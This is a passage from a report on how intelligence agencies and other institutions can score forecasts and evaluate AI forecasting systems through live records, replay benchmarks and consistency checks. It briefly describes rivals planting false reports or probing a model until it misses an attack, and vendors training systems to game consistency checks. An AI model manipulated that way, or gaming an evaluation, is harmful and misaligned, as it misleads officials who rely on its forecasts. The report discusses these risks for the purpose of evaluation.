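An agency could score every "likely" at the midpoint, 67.5%, but an analyst who meant 80% would then look underconfident. The lowest range is also too wide for some decisions. An embassy that would evacuate at a 2% risk of a coup can't tell from "almost no chance" whether to leave.

Analysts may not use the scale anyway. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief recalls working on thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used it. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, found that most of the officials and former analysts it interviewed preferred percentages. Under the directive, judgments should be accurate and agencies must review their reports, but no one has to record outcomes or calculate a score.

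### The Canadian record

One agency did attach numbers to its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal drafts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10, but the finished reports left the numbers out. Managers reviewed the forecasts, so each was partly the organisation's work. Two experts from outside the division later decided what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

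The researchers started with every judgment in the reports and kept those they could score:

| Judgments kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Final sample | 1,514 |

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate, with 94% on the right side of 50% and an AUROC of 0.94. In Murphy's decomposition, their Brier score was 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074. Lower scores are better, and this one is about 69% lower than the score from always forecasting the overall frequency.

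The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical managers and ministers learn to be cautious.

The researchers corrected the forecasts by raising their odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. They then rounded each result to the nearest point on the agency's scale, and the typical calibration error fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they measured this improvement on the same forecasts they had used to choose the power, which makes it look larger than it would on new forecasts. The rounding is also dangerous because it turns 10%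 into zero, so a minister could be told that an attack is impossible when an analyst had given it one chance in ten.

This record is close to a ledger, but it had no rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true, and about 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague to be clearly judged right or wrong. Counting those as partly right or unknown would raise the Brier score to 0.090, which is still good. Nobody else forecast the same questions, so the score can't show whether another expert or a simple rule would have done as well. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, converting the probability words in 2,013 of them into numbers. It again found that the forecasts were good but underconfident, and it found no support for the idea that the topics were simply easy.

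### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the US government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a more controlled test in which several teams of researchers competed to forecast the same world events most accurately by combining people's probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited volunteers from the public and won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis (2015)* covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the project. Forecasters who did well tended to keep doing well, which suggests that most of their success was not luck.

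The project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to training or teams and found that both helped. Training taught people to reason about probability and start from base rates. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of working in teams at about 10%. The project also gave more weight to its best forecasters, the superforecasters, and then made the combined forecast more extreme. In the examples in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an average of 80% became 95% and an average of 30% became 15%. Both changes are equivalent to raising the odds to a power of about 2.1, almost the same correction that the Canadian forecasts needed.

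The adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each give a ceasefire an 80% chance for separate reasons, their pooled evidence supports a forecast above 80%. Five runs of the same AI model share nearly all their evidence, so an agency that raised their average from 80% to 95% would probably be overconfident.

Perry World House reports that the Good Judgment Project, the tournament's winning team, outperformed the government's classified prediction market by 25–30%, but its source is an interview with Tetlock, who co-led the team. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) also reports that the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but gives no margin. The market's traders had security clearances, but they were volunteers trading for points and their prices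 were not the agencies' official assessments, which qualifies the popular claim that amateurs beat analysts who had access to secrets.

Researchers dispute whether the market itself beat official assessments. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so analysts who read them had to estimate the probability each forecast implied. Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate once they had read the reports. The tournament is therefore good evidence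 that skilled outsiders can forecast world events well, but the claim that they beat intelligence analysts is poorly documented.

### Why scorekeeping rarely lasted

The classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it. According to Samotin and colleagues, IARPA considered running a permanent service to be outside its research mandate, and no other office took responsibility for bringing the forecasts into regular analysis.

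The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Of these, 60% pointed to bureaucratic incentives, 56% to a lack of interest among decision-makers and 48% to doubts or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use. One analyst had assumed the market was for "people who were bored" and had no real job. Another interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of where they had been wrong. The researchers found most interviewees through earlier forecasting work, so the sample may lean towards people who wanted the market to succeed.

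One official objected that big decisions rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. The difference doesn't matter when a government would do the same at either figure, but it does if the government would move its ships once the risk reached 30%. The objection is stronger against the questions IARPA chose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, which made them less relevant to policy.

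Britain's version, a government forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 and spread more widely. A year later, The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, about 200 of them active each month. They could use only public information, which let people without clearances take part, and the site ranked them by accuracy. In 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters and began posting the same science and technology questions as INFER (2023), a US government-backed platform that has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER closed the joint topic on 1 January 2024.

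Perry World House presents Cosmic Bazaar as a model, but the evidence it gives is mostly the platform's number of users. Arc Digital noted that the results were not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the forecasts were accurate or had changed a decision.

Canadian analysts kept recording numbers for years, probably because they entered them while drafting reports they had to write anyway. Forecasting on the US market was an extra task that few analysts had a reason to take on. Recording an AI system's forecasts avoids part of this problem, since software can log them automatically and no human forecaster's career is at risk. But poor results could hurt the career of the manager who bought the system, so someone else should keep the record.

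### Testing AI advisers

Agencies are already using AI to write analysis. UjasusiBlog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025, one of which produced an intelligence report without a human analyst leading the work. Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* describes plans for AI "coworkers" and teams of agents, but neither disclosure is evidence of how accurate AI analysis is.

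Much of the published discussion concerns how people should work with these systems. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which two British intelligence bodies commissioned, considers how to communicate AI-assisted intelligence to senior officials. Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, says that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced and whether the information is reliable. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an agency to observe and interpret the world for them. On that view, it's reasonable to ask for the same evidence of reliability from a machine as from any other delegate.

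IARPA has tested machines on live forecasts before. It designed its Open Source Indicators programme (2012–2015) to judge automated systems by their warnings of real events such as riots and disease outbreaks. A later programme, Mercury, attempted something similar with intercepted communications. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (2016–2020) combined people and machines. An agency could therefore reuse methods it has already paid for.

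The new test should also measure how much classified information improves forecasts. For each question, the agency could run the same model twice, once with only public sources and once with the classified file added. It could also randomly assign analysts to two groups and give only one of them the file. If the file doesn't improve the model's score, the model may be misreading the file, or the file may contain little that the public sources don't. The first explanation is more likely if the analysts with the file forecast better than those without it.

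### Secret outcomes

An agency may never learn whether some of its forecasts were right, and the outcomes it does learn can be a biased sample. Suppose it asks whether each of 100 suspected sites is part of a weapons programme, and 40 of them are. A photograph or a defector can prove that a site is real, so the agency confirms 30 of the 40. Proving that a site is innocent is harder, and it manages this for only 12 of the other 60. (The figures are invented.)

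| | Forecast of 40% for every site | Forecast of 70% for every site |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the 42 settled sites | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brier score on all 100, if anyone knew | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The alarmist forecaster would score better in the ledger, although 40% was exactly right. The best protection is to base the main score on questions where either answer would become known, such as whether a country will test a missile by June, and to publish the share of other questions that nobody could settle.

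Judges should also settle questions, where they can, with evidence that is independent of the forecast's sources. If an informant's false report shapes the forecast and the same informant later confirms the outcome, the ledger will record a success. The search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion exposed the errors in the 2002 estimate because the search did not depend on the estimate's sources. Judges should reopen questions when archives or defectors provide better evidence.

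### Adversaries and warnings

Unlike a disease such as sepsis, a hostile government may try to find out what an agency expects and do something else. It can also plant false reports where an AI system will find them. Running the system on a classified network makes tampering harder, but the system may still read public news. If the agency uses a commercial model, a rival can buy access to the same one and try different ways of disguising a troop build-up until the model's forecast of an attack stays low. A good score from quiet years is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a rival that had prepared in this way. The agency can also have its own staff try to fool the system, but the results of these exercises are not part of the prospective record.

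Warnings are a further difficulty because, as in medicine, they can prevent the events they predict and then appear to have been wrong. US agencies' forecast of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine counts as a success because the invasion happened. Had Russia called it off because of the warning, the same forecast would have looked like a false alarm. A hospital can get around this problem by withholding its forecasts for a random group of patients, but no government would ignore a random share of its warnings of war.

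The agency can instead ask for the chance of an attack if its government takes no new action, and void the forecast if the government acts. As with policy forecasts, voiding shrinks and skews the record, in this case towards warnings that officials doubted. The agency can also score claims about facts that were already fixed when the warning arrived, such as whether the rival had ordered fuel and ammunition to the border. Captured documents or intercepted messages may establish those facts even if the attack never comes. But a rival can prepare an attack it has not yet decided to launch, so a good record on preparations is only partial evidence of skill at predicting attacks.

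Some disasters are so rare that even these methods give little help. Pooling data from many countries works for coups and civil wars, and the CIA-backed Political Instability Task Force has done this since 1994. If 160 countries each had a 2% chance of a coup every year, there would be about 32 coups in ten years. Nuclear attacks are too rare for pooling to help, so officials have to rely on precursors and the quality of the argument, and prediction records can't be their main standard.

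### Judgments that predict nothing

Analysts also spend much of their time on questions about the present and the past, such as why a general was dismissed. The Canadian study gives a rare estimate of how much. A quarter of the 3,881 judgments were explanations and 15% were conditional forecasts. The researchers could score only 39% of the judgments, but clearer wording and a numerical probability for every forecast would have raised this to about 60%.

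Analysts can sometimes test a judgment about motive by recording predictions that follow from it. For example, an analyst who thinks a leader is massing troops only to win concessions can give a low probability that the field hospitals and blood supplies needed for an invasion will arrive by a certain date. However, the leader may send them anyway to make the bluff convincing. An explanation of the motive for a murder that nobody expects to be repeated may yield no predictions, and then a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports it.

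### Auditing a secret record

An agency can publish hashes of its forecasts to prove later that it didn't rewrite them, without revealing them now. But a separate hash for each forecast would show how many the agency was making, and a sudden rise in that number could reveal a crisis.

To avoid this, the agency can publish a single hash at the same hour every day. A hash published on a quiet day looks no different from one published during a crisis. To produce the daily hash, the agency hashes each file together with a random secret, then pairs and hashes the results repeatedly until one hash remains. With 1,024 files, this takes ten rounds of pairing. An auditor can later check one forecast using its file, its secret and ten other hashes, without seeing any other forecast.

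Auditors with security clearances, perhaps working for a parliamentary committee, would hold the list of questions from the start. Each year they could draw a random sample, check the files against the published hashes, and settle the outcomes again. They could then publish the average score, the number of forecasts and the share left unsettled. When the agency declassifies the files decades later, historians could repeat the checks. The original hash function may become easier to break by then, so the agency should hash and timestamp the old records again with a newer function before that happens.

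The hashes can't show that the agency put every important question on the list. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI-assisted analysis leave a searchable, auditable log of the work, including the hypotheses analysts considered. If the software also logged every request for advice automatically, auditors could compare those requests with the ledger and find the questions nobody scored.

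A rival could use detailed published scores to find where the system is weak, so the public might see only one overall score. But an official who receives a warning about a particular country should see the system's record for that region beside the warning, along with the number of settled forecasts the record is based on.

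## What a live record costs and when a replay of the past will do

Running an AI forecaster is cheap. Most of the money for a live record goes to the people who write the questions, settle them and supply the human forecasts for comparison. The biggest drawback is the wait for outcomes.

In a survey of people who built bots for Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the top 15 winners reported spending about $1.40 a question on their models. Liptay and colleagues paid between $0.14 and $0.55 a question for agents built on a single model, and $1.68 for their most accurate system. FutureSearch puts the price above $3 a question for the newest models at maximum effort.

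Suppose a ministry wants a record of 500 questions, with a panel of eight experts answering each one. (That is the average number of superforecasters per question on ForecastBench, according to *AIA Forecaster*.)

| Task | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions by hand | 30 minutes each (a guess) | 250 hours |
| Settling them by hand | 13 minutes each, as in Bosse and colleagues' check | 108 hours |
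| Forecasts by eight experts | 15 minutes each per question (a guess) | 1,000 hours |
| One forecast per question by the AI | $1.40 each | $700 |

The ministry could save 800 hours of the experts' time by giving them only a random fifth of the questions. Revising the AI's forecasts every week would raise the cost of the model runs to about $36,000 if all 500 questions stayed open for a year.

Hospitals may pay more to determine patients' outcomes. If two doctors each spend ten minutes per patient reviewing the charts of 1,000 patients, the work takes about 330 hours of their combined time.

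### Waiting for a system that has gone

Spending more money can't shorten the wait for outcomes. If a ministry uses each version of a model for six months and asks it 50 questions, each with an answer due a year later, it will have stopped using that version before any of the answers arrive.

| Version | In use | Outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| First | January to June 2027 | January to June 2028 |
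| Second | July to December 2027 | July to December 2028 |
| Third | January to June 2028 | January to June 2029 |

When the first outcomes arrive, the ministry is already using the third version. The first version's record is complete a year after the ministry stopped using that version. Its 50 forecasts are enough to show that a system is terrible, but too few to rank two good ones. Asking 500 questions in January 2027 would produce a bigger record, but the ministry would still have to wait until 2028.

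Six months may even be an overestimate. FutureSearch's leaderboard in April 2026 listed agents built on Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and none of those models is on its leaderboard for June to August.

Hospitals with purpose-built models can keep a live record more easily. Epic's sepsis model went four years between versions, and its forecasts can be checked within hours or days. But a hospital that asks a commercial language model whether patients will be alive a year after surgery has the same problem as the ministry.

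The ministry could use an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw because its developer has published the weights. The ministry could then still be using the model when its record is complete. But the forecasts would be weaker. On FutureSearch's summer leaderboard, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.149. The model's knowledge would also become outdated while the ministry waited.

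### What carries over to the next version

The questions, settlement rules, outcomes and human forecasts stay useful when a new model replaces the old one. The old model's score is weaker evidence of how its successor will perform, though new versions are often better. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same research and prompt, the older model scored 0.138 and the newer one 0.129 (lower is better).

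An improvement to the software around one model may not help another. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had agents keep a running summary of the evidence along with a current probability. The summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 showed no gain. FutureSearch found that GPT-5.5 forecast better inside its developer's own agent software, at about four times the cost, but Claude Opus 4.8 at the same effort setting did no better inside its own developer's software.

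Running both versions on the same questions also shows how far apart their scores could be, even before any outcome is known. The square roots of their Brier scores can't differ by more than the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts. If the old version scores 0.16 and the gap is two percentage points, the new version must score between 0.144 and 0.176. If the gap is ten points, the range is 0.09 to 0.25, which is too wide to be useful. An old record is therefore good evidence about a new version only if the update changes the forecasts little.

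### Who should pay and keep the record

A record helps every institution considering buying the same system, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. The vendor could reasonably cover the cost, since it gains most from a good result, but the amount it pays should not depend on the score, and it should not choose the questions or the judges. An audit office, a medical regulator or a group of hospitals could keep the record. Each hospital would still need a small local test, because the right alert threshold for the same sepsis model varied widely between hospitals.

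Tournaments are another way to spread the cost. Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament had a $50,000 prize pool and 284 entrants, who paid for their own model runs. But prizes can tempt entrants to misreport what they believe.

### Replays on a frozen web

While the ministry waits a year for its first outcome, a developer with a good replay can test a change overnight. FutureSearch has built three editions of such a replay, called Bench to the Future. As the company explains on its website and in FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, it works as follows:

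1. While a question is still open, AI agents collect between 10,000 and 20,000 web pages that might bear on it, and FutureSearch stores copies.
2. After the outcome is known, FutureSearch gives the agent under test a simulated date from before the outcome, and a search tool.
3. The tool sends each search to Google, discards every result that isn't in the store, and writes new summaries from the stored text.
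4. The server enforces a cutoff date for each question, so no tool returns a later document, whatever the agent asks for.

Google's ranking can still leak later information, but the agent can't open a page that someone updated after the event.

FutureSearch pays $2,000 for one pass over the third edition's 1,907 questions, or more than $6,000 with the newest models at maximum effort. The set has since grown to 2,386 questions.

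Replays are most useful when a developer wants to find out why one system beats another. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of four models when each did its own research. When they gave all four the same research summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 0.141 to Opus's 0.153 (lower is better). A ministry that lets its AI search the web might therefore want a different model than a ministry that gives its AI a fixed file. A live test could make the same comparison, but each follow-up would require waiting for new outcomes.

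Replays also make it easier to study mistakes without hindsight. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious errors of reasoning in only 24. In one, the agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would hold a national strike of at least a week, relying on the union president's statement that the next stage would be "total". FutureSearch's best system gave 30%, because talks were making progress and the union usually allowed the government more time. No such strike took place. The 30% forecast also used only information from before the simulated cutoff, so the experts could tell that the agent's error was avoidable at the time.

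### Other ways to keep the answers out

FutureSearch has to collect pages while each question is open, so it must plan every new test months ahead. Three newer systems can reconstruct the information available on a past date without planning ahead. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of Reddit posts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) filters the live web. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a news archive with a filtered web in a system called FABench.

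| System | Questions | Protection against search leaks | Protection against memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | 216 from Polymarket | The database returns only posts written before the chosen date | All models tested are older than the questions |
| Agentic Time Machine | 61 from FutureX, 80 from Polymarket | A language model that knows the answer removes pages that reveal it or carry a later date | Models without search scored only 9 to 15 out of 100 on the FutureX set, so they probably remembered little |
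| FABench | 287, mostly written by AI | Half the results come from pages captured before the date; a language model that sees neither question nor answer screens the rest | All questions postdate the models' training cutoffs |

Hindcast has the simplest barrier and probably the strongest, since every post has an exact timestamp. But Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, and they set the forecast date one day before each market closed. The test therefore favours questions whose answers were nearly public, as Wang and colleagues point out. A ministry also needs to know how well a system forecasts when the public evidence is misleading.

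Agentic Time Machine shows how much the open web can inflate scores. When Chai and colleagues switched the filter on, the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. But a filter that is given the answer can distort the evidence. In one case it removed a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast turned out to be right. An agent that sees only the forecasts that failed has a harder task than a forecaster had at the time.

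That mistake can't occur with FABench's filter. The filter withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages, and a more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 (0.5%) that had passed despite containing later information. Wang and colleagues also ran agents with only the archive, which contains nothing from after the date, and these agents gained about four-fifths as much as agents with full search. Leaks therefore probably explain little of the gain. The question set is less secure because the team could see the outcomes when writing some of the questions.

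### Whether replays agree with live tests

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) compares replays using the benchmark's first edition with live forecasting, and concludes that replays "can produce results comparable to" those from open questions with the live internet. FutureSearch, which built the benchmark, later made the slightly stronger claim that the rankings track each other. This is modest support for using replays to judge today's systems, because the first edition had 299 questions and tested models from early 2025, and the evidence comes from the benchmark's developer.

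Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between replay scores and live scores on FutureX, based on 11 runs of five methods, 61 replay questions and one week of live results. Repeated runs of a method share the same live score, so there are at most five independent data points. With five points, a correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99.

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that has had both kinds of test.

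| Test | Size | AI's Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of ForecastBench | 498 questions | 0.108 | 0.111 for the superforecasters' median |
| Replay of betting markets | 1,610 forecasts on 322 markets | 0.126 | 0.111 for the market price |
| Live betting markets, August 2025 | 64 markets | 0.100 | Too few markets to separate the AI from the market price |

The claim that the system matches superforecasters is based on the first result. The live test can't confirm it, because no superforecasters took part. The better live score also doesn't mean that the system does better on live questions, since the markets were different.

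Search mattered far more in the live test than in the ForecastBench replay. Without search, the system's live Brier score was 3.6 times as high (lower is better). In the replay, the best search method improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114. A developer who had seen only the replay might have underrated search.

The replay against superforecasters was also lopsided, because a leak could help only the AI. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes, and the AI answered later. The Bridgewater team estimates that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. Murphy's replay has the same imbalance, since it compares a new system's replayed forecasts with forecasts that rival systems had submitted live. An audit flagged 1.5% of the new system's search results. The leaks may have made little difference, but the new system's 2.4-point lead over Cassi's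 system on the Brier Index would be more convincing if both had forecast live.

### Checks that need no outcomes

A forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 60% chance has made a mistake, whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores. Today's best agents rarely fail such simple tests.

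In FutureSearch's example of a subtler error, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These figures are consistent with the rules of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is at least an 87% chance that it will invade Austria, which is absurd.

FutureSearch has a language model look for such conflicts across a set of forecasts and revise the probabilities to remove them. Smaller revisions indicate a more consistent forecaster. Among nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The average revision ranged from 0.96 percentage points per question for the most consistent agent, which was also the most accurate, to 2.04 for the least consistent, which was also the least accurate. Consistency scores separated 26 of the 36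 pairs of agents, while Brier scores separated 22.

Repairing inconsistencies can also improve forecasts. The revisions improved all nine agents' scores, four of them significantly, by between 0.002 and 0.003. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model trained to revise another system's forecasts achieved a larger gain, cutting the Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.138.

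Consistency checks are especially attractive for questions about 2040 because they can be scored without waiting for the answer. But the evidence that consistency tracks accuracy comes from questions that were settled within months. An agent that answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent but useless, and a vendor could train its system to score well on consistency without learning anything about the world. The language model that does the checking may also give higher scores to agents that share its mistaken assumptions. The checks are therefore useful for finding systems to reject or repair, but passing them is a poor reason to trust a system's advice on a pension reform.

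### What replays cannot settle

A team that tests every change on the same questions will keep some changes that scored better only by luck. Suppose it tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each comparison has an independent standard error of 0.0015. The best change will appear to improve the score by about 0.003. FutureSearch's system once led the strongest single-model agent by 0.010, so a few lucky choices could account for much of a lead that size. The team can hold some questions back for a final test, but those questions become less useful each time it uses them to make a choice.

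New models create a second problem, because freezing the web does not remove what a model learned in training. Bench to the Future's second edition used questions from October 2025. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use information from after that month when it answered them, so within months the set was no longer a reliable test of a leading model.

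FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5 more thoroughly because its stated cutoff of May 2026 fell close to the dates of the questions. The model failed all five recall questions about events in May, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and its lead was no larger on questions that settled soon after its training. FutureSearch found no sign of leaked outcomes but accepts that more recent background knowledge may have helped.

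No check can make a replay of a ten-year forecast valid, because every current model has learned about those ten years. *Backtesting with LLMs* mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model only on data from before 2019 and ask it to predict events such as the pandemic. That would test forecasting methods, but it wouldn't show how accurately this year's commercial models predict events in 2036.

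A public replay also leaves out the institution's own work. A ministry could build a private replay from its archives by giving a system an old request for advice and only the files that existed when the request was made. Commercial models were probably not trained on those files, though their training data may include how the policy turned out. A private replay would still not show how officials use the advice or how often the system crashes on a busy day.

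FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as the final check. Its system ranked second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench, so its replay results don't come only from overfitting. The company sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in both the live and the replay results. But it warns customers of Stockfisher, its service for forecasting company finances five or more years ahead, that even rigorous backtesting doesn't guarantee accuracy in practice.

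### What evidence to require at each stage

During development, replays and consistency checks are enough for the developer to discard weak versions and choose a few finalists, as long as the answers to the questions became known after every model was trained and the search tool uses a frozen or well-screened archive. Before approval, someone independent of the vendor should test the finalists on questions the developer has never used.

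The evidence for approval should depend on how soon outcomes arrive and how much harm a bad forecast could do.

| Time until outcomes | Low stakes, such as planning staff rotas | High stakes, such as treatment or evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | A live record of a few hundred forecasts | A live record big enough to detect the smallest difference that matters; in medicine, a silent trial followed by a randomised trial if the advice will change treatment |
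| Months to a year | An independent replay, with a live record from the first day of use | An independent replay and a live record on related short-term questions; approval lapses unless the first year's outcomes meet a standard set in advance |
| Several years | Replays of shorter forecasts and consistency checks | No reliance on the forecast alone; officials treat it as one opinion, check its reasoning and record forecasts of early milestones |

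A replay alone can justify approval only when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A ministry choosing software to predict how many calls its helpline will get next spring can rely on a replay, and correct the staffing if the forecasts prove wrong. An embassy can't undo a decision to stay, so it should wait for live results even if a replay looks excellent.

After approval, the institution should keep a live record for as long as it uses the system. When the vendor releases a new version, the institution can run both versions on the same open questions and test both on a fresh replay. If their forecasts barely differ and the replay shows no loss of accuracy, it can switch and keep recording. If the forecasts differ a lot, the new version should go through approval too, and the institution should keep using the old one until the new one passes.
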